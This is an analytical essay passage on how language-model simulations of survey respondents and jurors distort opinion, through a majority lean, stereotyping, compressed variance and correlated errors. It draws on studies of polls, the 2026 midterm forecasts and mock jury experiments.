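| Simulation | A says yes | B says yes | Total | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 60% | 20% | 54% | 40 |
| Majority lean, b = 3 | 77% | 2% | 66% | 76 |
| Modal collapse | 100% | 0% | 85% | 100 |

The middle row applies the sharpening formula to each group separately. In a sample of 1,000 people, 30 of the 150 members of B should say yes, but with b = 3 only about two simulated members do. Two randomly chosen members of B disagree 32% of the time in reality and 3% in the simulation. Disagreement within group A falls less, from 48% to 35%, because its members are more evenly divided to begin with.

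The gap widens because the two groups have opposite majorities, so the lean pushes A up and B down. It grows by a factor of 1.9, close to the roughly twofold exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured in post-trained models. That match is poor evidence that b is 3 in real models, because the factor depends heavily on where the groups start. The same formula gives very different results for other pairs:

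| A says yes | B says yes | Real gap | Gap with b = 3 | Gap after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 4 | 12 | 100 |
| 60% | 20% | 40 | 76 | 100 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 20 | 7 | 0 |

When two groups are just on either side of an even split, sharpening multiplies the gap between them by about b. When both groups mostly answer yes, sharpening may hardly change the gap or may shrink it, and full collapse removes it. A model with a constant lean toward the majority can therefore exaggerate group differences in one survey and understate them in another because the questions differ. In both surveys, it underrepresents dissenters within each group.

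### The national answer and the stereotype

If a model leans toward the majority answer within each group, the result is stereotyping, since nearly every simulated member of B gives the answer people associate with B. A model could also make the opposite mistake and give members of B the country's most common answer. In the example that answer is yes, which 80% of B rejects. If everyone in the simulation says yes, the difference between the groups disappears.

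A milder version of this mistake is harder to notice. If each group's average moves halfway toward the national total, A comes out at 57% and B at 37%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20, but the total is still correct at 54%.

The two mistakes misrepresent different people. A stereotyped simulation of B leaves out the 30 members who support the policy but represents the 120 who oppose it fairly well. A simulation that gives B the national answer misrepresents those 120, and a government that relied on it would think the policy had support in a community where most people oppose it.

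Stereotypes can also be false, as when the model that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a Russian persona a view that only a minority of Russians hold. Such misportrayal differs from flattening, which can reduce a complex identity to a few fixed traits even when the model gets the group's most common answer right. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) cites work by Wang and others that found flattening of identity groups.

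We can tell which mistake a model is making by comparing a group's simulated average with its real average and the national average. If the simulated average for B is between its real 20% and the national 54%, the model has pulled B toward the country. If it is below 20%, the model has exaggerated B's difference from the country. This test works best for groups whose majority disagrees with the national majority, because when the two agree, giving everyone the national majority's answer produces the same result as giving everyone the group majority's answer.

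The experiment by Li and colleagues seems to contain both mistakes. On immigration, nearly every persona gave the national answer. On abortion, the answer that became dominant when the personas were given a religion looks more like a stereotype of religious people.

### Pew's digital twins

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), published on September 30, 2026, Pew Research Center researchers gave AI models profiles of people, had these digital twins answer survey questions, and compared the results with high-quality opinion polls. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make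 some answers look nearly universal. Pew isn't a neutral party, since it relies on interviewing people for its research and believes that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion.

A lean toward the majority view inside each group can produce both of that chapter's findings, on different questions. The findings may seem to conflict because groups can't differ much on an answer that nearly everyone gives. With b = 3, groups that are 70% and 90% in favour come out at 93% and 99.9%, which looks like a national consensus, while groups that are 60% and 20% in favour come out 76 points apart.

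This lean doesn't explain why the twins did worst for Republicans and Black adults, because the size of the error it produces depends only on how divided a group is. If a simulation does badly for the same group across many questions, the more likely causes are a slant or a lack of information about that group.

Language models don't always represent Republicans least accurately. In Verasight's test of digital twins, Morris and colleagues found average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. All three were well above the whole-sample error of 6.6 points, which was therefore a poor guide to accuracy within groups.

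### Party labels and Black Republicans

Shor and colleagues studied which parts of a respondent's profile determine a model's simulated answer. They had about 30 models stand in for respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and answer 30 of its policy questions. Their paper is an unfinished draft, but it covers far more models and issues than most studies of this kind.

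In a comparison of party groups, all 31 models had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-5 mini's median error was 19 points for Republicans and 11 for Democrats, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 33 and 20. The draft gives a finer breakdown for GPT-3.5, an older model. The last column shows how often the simulation put the correct side ahead.

| Group | People | Average error (points) | Issues with the right majority |
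|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error within the three party groups, weighted by their size, is 20.6 points. That is twice the error for respondents as a whole, so about half of it cancels out when we add the groups together. Errors cancel only if they run in opposite directions, so the parties must have come out either too far apart or too close together on many issues.

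Other parts of the draft suggest that the models placed the parties too far apart. Shor and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait predicted people's real answers and how strongly it predicted the simulated ones. The models relied heavily on party for every issue in the study, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. The researchers also used the answers to all 30 questions to place real and simulated respondents on one left–right scale. Almost all the models appear to have exaggerated the distance between the parties on that scale.

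If party decides the answer, a model will treat a Black Republican mostly as a Republican. Shor and colleagues argue that performance deteriorates substantially for rare groups such as this one, which matters because proponents often recommend simulation for people pollsters struggle to reach. Their figures support the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 was worse at identifying which side most Black Republicans took. It was right on 83% of issues for white Republicans but 50% for Black Republicans, the rate expected from guessing between two sides. Its average error for Black Republicans was much larger than for the public but slightly smaller than for white Republicans.

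One explanation for this combination is that Black Republicans are more evenly divided than white Republicans on many issues, so an error of the same size more often puts the wrong side ahead. Another is that most Black Republicans oppose the party's usual position on some of these issues, but the model gave them that position anyway. Both are consistent with the reliance on party, and we can't tell from the averages which is right.

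GPT-3.5's estimates also changed with the order in which respondents' traits were listed. Shor and colleagues took the profiles of 200 respondents and shuffled the order of the demographic and ideological facts 100 times, without changing the facts or their wording. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of support ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points across the 30 questions, and was at least 10 points on 13 of them. The largest gap was on whether to allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, where estimated support ranged from 21% to 41%.

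A hundred runs are bound to include a few extreme ones, so the typical change was smaller, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.3 to 4.0 points. Some of this may be randomness in the model's answers. If GPT-3.5 had drawn all 200 answers on that abortion question at random, each with a 31% chance of support, the standard deviation would have been 3.3 points. The actual figure was 4.0, so order probably had an effect there. On most of the other questions, randomness could explain the spread.

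An order effect would be a particular problem for people whose traits predict different answers. If a profile lists someone's race and party, their order could determine which one the model's answer follows. But the experiment measured only the total for all 200 respondents, so it doesn't show whether mixed groups were more sensitive to order.

### Race and gender together in climate opinion

A simulation can be fairly accurate for women and for Black people and still misrepresent Black women. Kim, Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025). They gave six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3, the demographic profiles of 978 respondents to a nationally representative US survey about climate change. The profiles left out facts more closely related to climate change, such as membership in an environmental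 group. The models answered 20 questions for each person, and the researchers compared these answers with the respondents' own.

The simulated answers varied 27.9% less than the real ones, and differences between groups were generally smaller too. The models overestimated concern about climate change in less concerned groups and underestimated it in more concerned ones. This moved the groups toward the national answer without making them identical, which is the opposite of what Pew found.

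Sharpening could still have contributed, because many survey questions offer a scale of answers. If the most common answer in nearly every group is a moderate one, such as "somewhat worried", a model that always gives the most common answer will make the groups look alike. But sharpening alone can't explain why the models gave Black women a pattern of opinion that holds only for other women.

In the real survey, white and Hispanic women were more concerned than men of the same race, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. In the models' answers, women were more concerned than men in all three groups. Kim and colleagues found that the models' difference between women and men was 3.0 points (hundredths of the opinion scale) too low among white respondents, 4.2 points too high among Black respondents, and 3.7 points too low among Hispanic respondents, though the evidence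 for the Hispanic figure is weaker.

Checking only the gender gap would show a modest error of 2.1 points in one direction and miss the reversal among Black respondents. White people provided about two thirds of the observations, so their pattern dominates the overall figure. A model that has learned how women and men differ nationally has mostly learned how white women and white men differ. Applying that difference to Black Americans is a version of the national-answer mistake, but it misstates the gap between two groups instead of the answer itself.

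Very conservative people were the main exception to the shrinking differences. After adjusting for other traits, the models overstated their difference from moderates by 7.7 points. The error was concentrated among Black respondents. On average, the models' answers were 15.5 points too low for Black people who called themselves very conservative, but only 1.1 points too low for white people who did. The models may have applied a stereotype of climate scepticism to anyone described as "very conservative", which fit white respondents fairly well but Black respondents badly.

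Kim and colleagues also split these respondents by gender. Very conservative Black men came out 19 points too low and very conservative Black women 5 points too high, while Hispanic women came out 14 points too low and Hispanic men 10 points too high. These figures deserve much less weight. Judging by the number of observations, the study had only about 100 Black respondents. The combined average for the very conservative ones was −15.5, so about 85% of them must have been men, and the women's figure may come from a handful of people.

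The models also disagreed about conservatives. Llama 3 put them 7.5 points closer to moderates than they really were, while GPT-5 put them 2.7 points further away. But all six models understated how concerned women were relative to men. Switching models could therefore change the simulated political divide considerably without removing the error about women.

### When each mistake appears

The evidence for stereotyping is strongest where the prompt names a trait that people routinely connect with the question, as they do party with policy or religion with abortion. Naming a party led to stereotyped answers in the draft by Shor and colleagues, as did the phrase "very conservative" among Kim's respondents. The evidence for a pull toward the national answer comes from subjects where the traits in the profile predict opinion less well. Race, gender and income are weak predictors of views on climate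 change, and the models' answers differed too little between most groups.

Models also seem to distort group differences more when the prompt gives only one trait. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only a person's gender, the simulated difference between women and men was 13.5 points too large. When the profile also included race, it was 2.1 points too small. The twofold exaggeration that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured also came from prompts with a single trait. A pollster who asks a model for "a woman's view" or "a Democrat's view" should therefore expect a larger distortion than one who supplies a full profile.

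These patterns come from a few studies that used different models, subjects and prompts, and none was designed to separate the two mistakes. Verasight's twins fit the patterns badly, because simulated Democrats and Republicans came out too moderate even though their profiles named a party. The way the company built the twins may explain this.

Researchers could test without much difficulty whether stereotyping depends on single, salient traits. They could choose questions on which a minority's most common answer differs from the national one, then simulate the same real respondents with prompts that list one trait, then progressively more. If stereotyping does depend on single traits, the minority's simulated average should start too far from the national figure and move toward it as traits are added. They would also need to measure disagreement within the minority at each step.

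### The reply that small human samples are noisy too

Defenders of simulation can answer that ordinary polls also measure small groups poorly. A survey of 1,000 people includes about 150 members of group B. If 20% of the group would say yes, the survey's estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. A group that makes up 1% of the public would get about ten interviews, and the margin would be about 25 points. A model can simulate thousands of members of any group for very little money.

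The extra simulated people don't help much, because they repeat the same error. With b = 3, simulated B comes out at 2% instead of 20%, an error of more than 18 points, however many twins the pollster creates. Interviewing n real members of B gives a typical chance error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 18 points when n is 5. Five interviews would therefore be about as accurate as the simulated sample, and 150 would be more than five times as accurate.

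GPT-3.5's estimates of Black Republicans' opinions were off by an average of 26.9 points. Estimating the group's opinions from three randomly chosen members would give an average error of at most 25 points on a yes-or-no question, however the group was split. The real survey interviewed 121 of them, which gives an average chance error of at most about 4 points. That is too small to explain GPT-3.5's error, though it could explain the small difference from white Republicans.

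For very small groups, some of a simulation's apparent error can come from the human survey used as the benchmark. In Verasight's first test of synthetic sampling, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found an average error of 8 points across the main demographic groups. Passages quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) give errors as large as 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Donald Trump, and about 30 points for one smaller group. If a benchmark survey included only 15 members of that smaller group, chance alone could put the human figure off by an average of 10 points. The same problem applies to the very conservative Black women Kim discusses.

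In its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight found that switching to GPT-5 and adding voter data did not reliably improve accuracy, and that the simulations still failed at the subgroup level. Newer models and more data might yet reduce the remaining error.

Pollsters also have better ways to deal with small samples than taking the raw figure. They can deliberately interview more people from a minority and weight them down in the total. With 400 members of B, the margin of error falls to about 4 points. Or they can use multilevel regression and poststratification, which, as Shor and colleagues explain, borrows information from larger groups to estimate smaller ones. In its simplest form, the result is a weighted average:

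estimate for B = w × (B's own sample) + (1 − w) × (what the wider population suggests)

The weight w rises with the number of people interviewed in B. With 15 interviews, w might be about one half. If 20% of those 15 people and 54% of the population say yes, the estimate is 37%.

That is the same answer the simulation gave when it pulled B halfway toward the national total. A defender could reasonably say that some of the compression Kim and colleagues criticise is what a careful statistician would do with little information about a group. But the statistician's estimate moves closer to B's real opinions as more of its members answer, because w approaches 1. Simulating more members of B adds no new answers from the group, so the model's estimate stays the same.

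## What a majority lean does to a simulated poll and a simulated jury

Pollsters usually want to know which side is ahead and by how much. A majority lean leaves the same side ahead but makes its lead too large. Simulated juries are more sensitive to the lean because an American criminal jury has to be unanimous to convict. One or two dissenters can therefore change the outcome, and the lean removes dissenters.

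### The winner and the margin

With b = 3 in the sharpening formula, a yes-or-no poll comes out like this:

| Real share for yes | Simulated share | Real lead (points) | Simulated lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 2 | 6 |
| 55% | 65% | 10 | 29 |
| 60% | 77% | 20 | 54 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 80 | 99.7 |

Yes wins in every row, so anyone who only wanted the winner has the right answer. A campaign deciding where to spend its money does not. It might give up on a district where it is 10 points behind because the simulation puts it 29 behind. (These figures sharpen the whole public at once. If the personas fall into opposing camps, the exaggerations partly cancel, as they did in the town's two neighbourhoods.)

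*Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. The simulated choices were more consistent with the human ones in simple majority votes than on complex ballots that ask for several preferences, which fits the idea that simulations reproduce simple outcomes better than detailed ones.

A lean also distorts how a simulated poll shows change over time. When support rises 2 points, from 49% to 51%, the simulated figure rises 6 points, from 47% to 53%. When support for a popular policy falls from 90% to 85%, the simulated figure falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%, so a pollster would probably miss the drop.

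All this assumes that the model's estimate of public opinion is accurate. Suppose 55% of the public says yes, but the model's estimate is 45%. Without sharpening, the simulated poll is 10 points too low. With b = 3, it shows 35% for yes, which is almost 20 points too low. The risk is greatest on close questions, where a small error in the estimate can put the wrong side ahead. Something like this may have happened on the economic support question in the Korean study, where the personas put the real majority far behind.

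### Averages that look right

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues showed early on how much an accurate average can hide. They used "feeling thermometers", on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. For each of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2016 and 2020, they had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play someone with the same age, race, party, ideology and other traits 30 times.

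Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a generous test, but the simulated answers also ranked the groups in largely the same order of popularity. They varied much less than people's answers, however, especially about racial and religious groups. There were also errors of 10 to 20 points when the results were broken down by party and race. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats do.

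Too little variation can ruin the planning of a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. For a 99% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people to interview is roughly

n = (4.3 × standard deviation ÷ size of the change)²

ChatGPT's answers implied a change of 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1, so detecting it would take about 30 people (Bisbee and colleagues calculate 33). The human answers showed a change of 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, which would take about 300 people to detect. A researcher who trusted the simulation and interviewed 33 real partisans would detect the change less than a third of the time.

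Bisbee and colleagues also ran a regression of the kind political scientists use to estimate how each trait affects a rating when the others stay fixed. In 48% of cases, the effect estimated from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those, or roughly 15% of all estimates, it had the opposite sign. The estimates for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party were too strong, and those for most other traits were considerably worse.

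ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, but newer models have the same problem. Lukauskas (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, scored simulated respondents on how well they preserved the relationships among people's answers. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that used no language model and was fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The models got the direction of most relationships right, but they used too little of the response scale. A simple classifier could tell simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly.

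### What a thousand simulated answers are worth

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 points, because individual departures from the average mostly cancel out. Simulated answers also share the model's errors, which don't cancel out.

Survey statisticians met the same problem with people interviewed in clusters, such as neighbours, who tend to resemble one another. Their formula is

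effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of answers and r is the average correlation between any two of them. It comes from the variance of an average. For n independent answers the variance is σ²/n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same variance.

| Simulated answers | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 |
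|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 10 |

With r = 0.05, for instance, 1,000 answers are worth 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20 people. No number of answers can be worth more than 1/r people.

For a simulated poll, r depends on how wrong the model tends to be. On evenly divided yes-or-no questions, it is about t²/0.25, where t is the typical error that remains no matter how many answers the pollster collects. A typical error of 7 points makes r about 0.02, so 1,000 simulated answers are about as informative as answers from 49 people. This would explain why Morris and colleagues gained almost nothing by raising the number of twins from 500 to 5,000.

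A pollster can't find r from the simulated poll alone. On a single question, 1,000 simulated answers can look exactly like 1,000 independent flips of a biased coin, and the shared error shows only in a comparison with human answers on many questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) make such a comparison in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They take questions with known human results, build a confidence interval from the first k simulated answers to each, and look for the largest k at which the intervals still nearly always contain the human result. With too many answers, the interval narrows around the model's average and excludes the public's. After adjusting for the extra width they build into the intervals, they estimate that GPT-4o is worth about 58 people on 385 of Pew's opinion questions. On school mathematics questions, none of the eight models they tested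 was worth much more than 20 people.

A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Answers from newer models may be equivalent to a larger random sample than GPT-4o's are, but a pollster can't tell how large from the number of answers collected.

The conventional margin of error is especially misleading when a model leans toward the majority answer, because it shrinks as the answers become more alike. The margin is 3.0 points for 600 yes answers out of 1,000, 2.6 points for 770, and zero for 1,000, so the poll looks most precise when the model has removed all disagreement.

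Effective sample size can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is, because it treats the shared error as random, as if the model's estimates were too high on one question and too low on the next. A model with a consistent slant makes similar errors on related questions, and averaging over those questions won't remove them.

*AI polls are fake polls* states the objection more broadly. A poll collects new data about what people think, but silicon sampling only runs a model and collects none. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, grants that this matters less for forecasting, since nobody needs to talk to voters to predict an election. He considers language models excellent at prediction and says the dispute is about measurement. A model could predict the winner from past results and the president's approval rating and still be useless for finding out what changed voters'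 minds last month.

### Simulated polls of the 2026 midterms

Elections are a good test of forecasts if the forecaster finishes before the result is known and the model can't have read the result in training. There were two such tests in the American midterms of November 2026, and the simulations erred in opposite directions.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated a national survey on the House elections. They gave their personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, 10 points more than in the polling average, and Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias. But the actual Democratic lead was also bigger than the polls had suggested. It was 13.2 points as of November 10, with some votes still uncounted, according to figures Verasight published. The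 simulation was therefore 5.5 points too high and the polling average 4.5 points too low. The simulation predicted the right winner but exaggerated the margin. A majority lean would have this effect, but so would a slant toward the Democrats in a year when they won.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the company drew 1,000 personas from a detailed model of the electorate and had GPT-6-sol estimate each persona's probability of voting for each party. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

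| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. It also chose the simulation method, and a rival might have built a better one. One extra correct winner in 14 races proves little, and the company used preliminary returns.

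The errors in the margin are more informative. Squaring the root-mean-square error gives the square of the average error plus the variance around it. Without the average tilt toward the Republicans, the root-mean-square error would be about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. So the simulation's stronger tilt, shared across the states, accounts for roughly two thirds of its disadvantage in squared error, and adding more personas would not have corrected it.

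This wasn't a clean test of a majority lean. GPT-6-sol reported probabilities, which limits sharpening, and it understated the gaps between demographic groups. The largest errors were among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Verasight had matched its personas to the 2024 result, which may have tied the forecast too closely to the previous election.

### Twelve jurors

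Suppose that 90% of the public would vote to convict after hearing the evidence. If a court draws 12 jurors at random and they vote before influencing one another, the chance that all of them vote to convict is 0.9¹², or 28%, so 72% of juries start with at least one dissenter. With b = 3, each simulated juror votes to convict 99.9% of the time, and only about 1.6% of simulated juries start with a dissenter.

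| Public in favour of conviction | Real juries unanimous for conviction on the first ballot | Simulated, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| 75% | 3% | 65% |
| 90% | 28% | 98% |

If 60% of the public would convict, 67% of real juries would start with a majority for conviction, 16% with a majority for acquittal, and the rest evenly split. In the simulation, 96% start with a majority for conviction and fewer than 1% with a majority for acquittal, though unanimity is still rare. A defence lawyer using the simulation to advise on a plea bargain would greatly underestimate the chance that a jury starts with a majority for acquittal.

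These figures assume that model jurors lean as strongly as b = 3 implies, which only experiments with them can establish. They also assume that the jurors vote independently. The 90% already accounts for real jurors hearing the same evidence, but simulated jurors may have more in common than that. For example, all 12 may misread the evidence in the same way because they come from the same model.

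To see what this adds, suppose that on one run in five the model settles on a single verdict for the whole jury, and on the other four the jurors vote independently. The correlation between any two jurors is then 0.2. With no lean at all and a public that is 60% for conviction, the chance of unanimity is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6¹² = 12% for conviction

and 8% for acquittal, where real juries would be unanimous about 0.2% of the time. (This is an extreme way to produce the correlation. A smoother one gives about 7% for conviction.) By the formula for effective sample size, the 12 jurors are worth 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.2), or fewer than four independent ones.

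A lean and a correlation between jurors both remove dissenters, but a lean makes nearly every jury favour the same side over repeated runs. With correlated jurors, one jury may be unanimous for conviction and the next for acquittal, so a lawyer who runs only one simulated jury could get a confident answer in either direction.

### Real juries follow their majorities

A defender of simulated juries can reply that the missing dissenters rarely matter, because real juries usually reach the verdict most jurors favored at the start. The classic evidence comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). As *The Hung Jury* recounts, judges filled in questionnaires for them on 3,576 jury trials. Kalven and Zeisel also interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had first voted. The side with the majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. *Jury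 Research in America* cites two other studies for a similar figure. According to *A Jury of One*, Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation played no significant part, and likened it to developing a photograph that jurors had already taken.

The arithmetic makes this reply stronger than it first appears. A jury that follows its first majority is itself a way of sharpening opinion. Suppose the initial majority always wins and a coin toss settles any tie:

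| Public in favour of conviction | Real juries that convict | One simulated juror who convicts, b = 3 | Simulated juries that convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 65% | 84% |
| 60% | 75% | 77% | 98% |
| 75% | 97% | 96% | over 99.9% |

When b is about 3, one simulated juror that leans toward the majority is a good stand-in for a whole majoritarian jury, so the lean needn't ruin a forecast of the verdict. But if a lawyer assembles 12 such jurors and counts their votes, the majority gets its advantage twice, first from each juror's lean and again from the vote count.

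A majority lean hardly changes the likely verdict when 90% of the public would convict. More than 999 in 1,000 real juries would start with a majority for conviction, and so would practically every simulated one. The same is true of other lopsided cases, provided the model correctly identifies which side most people would take.

Kalven and Zeisel's figure is less informative about close cases because it is an average. Suppose that 80% of juries start out lopsided and their majorities win 97% of the time. The overall figure would still be 90% if majorities won only 62% of the time in the remaining, closely divided juries.

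Later research also casts some doubt on the idea that the verdict is settled before deliberation. Researchers who interviewed former felony jurors again found that first ballots predicted verdicts well. But the jurors had probably influenced one another before the first ballot, so some of the apparent initial majority may have come from discussion rather than from what each juror thought on entering the room.

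In experiments with mock juries, MacCoun and Kerr (1988) found that a group favouring acquittal tended to be more persuasive than an equally large group favouring conviction, as one might expect when the law tells jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's study would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of trials. The jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in only 3%. A simulation that only counts initial votes will miss this asymmetry, and a majority lean makes the error worse whenever most people favour conviction.

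### What the unanimity rule protects

The US Supreme Court thought the difference between requiring 10 jury votes and requiring 12 mattered enough to abandon a position it had held since 1972. The difference would matter little if a jury's initial majority always decided the verdict. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by 10 votes to 2. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court held that a state, like the federal government, needs a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious offence. Its opinion traced Louisiana's rule to an 1898 convention whose delegates wanted to make Black jurors' votes count for nothing. Under a 10–2 rule, a jury can include two people from a minority and convict without answering either of them.

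A unanimity rule gives each juror a veto, so the majority has to persuade any dissenters or at least wear them down. When 90% of the public would convict, 89% of real juries start with at least 10 votes for conviction, but only 28% start with 12. The 61% that start with 10 or 11 could convict at once under the old Louisiana rule but have to keep talking under *Ramos*. In the simulation with b = 3, almost 100% of juries start with at least 10 votes and 98% start with 12. A researcher who used this simulation to compare the two rules would conclude that unanimity hardly matters.

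The law also tries to make sure some jurors see the case differently. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the Supreme Court required courts to draw jurors from a fair cross-section of the community, though no individual jury has to mirror it. A cross-section brings in people whose experience may lead them to doubt a witness others believe. Giving personas varied biographies can't do the same for a simulated jury if they all give the common answer or each gives its group's stereotyped answer.

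### Hung juries, jury selection and damages

A jury hangs when its members can't agree on a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that one or two jurors seldom hold out to the end unless others sided with them at the start. The share of juries that begin with three or more dissenters therefore roughly indicates how many could hang. When 75% of the public would convict, 61% of real juries begin with that many dissenters, compared with 0.8% of simulated ones. When 90% would convict, the shares are 11% of real juries and fewer than one in a million simulated ones. Most of these juries would still reach a verdict, but a simulation that almost never produces them can't estimate how often juries hang.

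Lawyers choosing a jury compare candidates, and a lean distorts the differences between candidates just as it does the gaps between groups in a poll. If 90% of people like the first candidate would convict and 70% of people like the second, the real difference of 20 points shrinks to 7 in the simulation with b = 3. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the difference grows from 10 points to 29. A lawyer relying on the simulation could waste an objection on a juror who barely differs from the replacement and overlook a real difference between two others.

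In civil trials, jurors may also have to decide how much money to award, and the most common answer can be far from the average. Suppose that half of potential jurors would award $100,000, 30% would award $250,000 and 20% would award $1 million. The average is $325,000. Raising each share to the power of 3 and rescaling gives 78%, 17% and 5%, and the average falls to about $170,000. About 93% of real 12-person juries would include at least one juror who starts at $1 million, but only 46% of simulated juries would. An insurer that relied on the simulation to decide whether to settle would underestimate both the expected award and the chance that a juror will argue for the largest one.

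## How simulated jurors compare with human ones

The simulated juries above assumed a lean of b = 3, and experiments with model jurors support only part of that assumption. Model jurors disagree with one another much less than people do, but the answer they settle on is often not the one most people give. A common measure of accuracy also gives them higher scores for agreeing with one another.

### One confession, four wordings

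In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) compared three models with about 1,200 Americans eligible to serve on federal juries. The participants imagined a joint trial of two men, George and William, for armed robbery. They read a statement George had made to the police, which they were told to treat as credible. They then rated how much more likely it made them to find William guilty, from 0 ("not more likely at all") to 10 ("100% more likely").

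Each participant saw one of four versions of George's confession. In the first, George says that he and William committed the robbery. The second replaces William's name with "the other person", and the third replaces it with a blank. In the fourth, George describes a conversation with a man named John on the drive to the crime, and William later testifies that he was in the car. The wording matters legally because American courts sometimes let a jury hear a confession that points to a codefendant indirectly, but generally not one that names him.

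At first Harrington and Stillwell let the models invent their own jurors. These included Michael Scott, the manager from the television comedy *The Office*, and a 102-year-old marine biologist and DJ. For the main experiment, they instead gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 the sex, ethnicity, party, income and education of each real participant, and had the models rate the statement that person had read.

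| | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between a simulated juror's rating and the real person's, regardless of which is higher. The signed error keeps the direction of each gap, so ratings that are too high cancel out ratings that are too low. GPT-4.1's signed error was almost zero, but its ratings could still have been too high for one version of the confession and too low for another.

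Claude's low ratings came almost entirely from the two versions with an unnamed accomplice. People rated those about 6.3 on average, and Claude rated them about 1.9. On the other two versions, the averages were about 5.9 for people and 5.4 for Claude. A judge who consulted Claude would conclude that removing William's name protects him, but the human participants found the versions without his name at least as damaging, on average, as the other two.

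Claude's jurors were also most alike in the two versions with an unnamed accomplice. The standard deviation of people's ratings was between 2.2 and 2.7, depending on their level of education, while Claude's was between 0.2 and 0.7. Claude's ratings were as uniform as they would be under modal collapse, but they were far from the typical human rating.

On the other two versions, Claude's standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.6, which Harrington and Stillwell describe as closely matching the human ones. The figures don't support this, because they combine both versions. If Claude had answered 7.7 for every juror who read one version and 3.1 for every juror who read the other, the standard deviation would be 2.3 even though jurors who read the same version all agreed.

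The article gives no standard deviations for GPT-4.1 or Gemini, but it reports that some groups of jurors were unanimous. When George named William, GPT-4.1 answered 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors with only a high school diploma, and all 64 with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000. Harrington and Stillwell think the model treated identity as a rule that fixed the answer. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 answered 9 for nearly everyone. If it did so for 99% of jurors regardless of identity, a group of 46 would be unanimous 63% of the time.

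The model playing the jurors mattered far more than the group they belonged to. Claude's ratings were too low for every ethnic, party, income and education group in the article's tables, by 1.8 to 2.6 points. Gemini's were too high for all of them, by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and GPT-4.1's were always within half a point.

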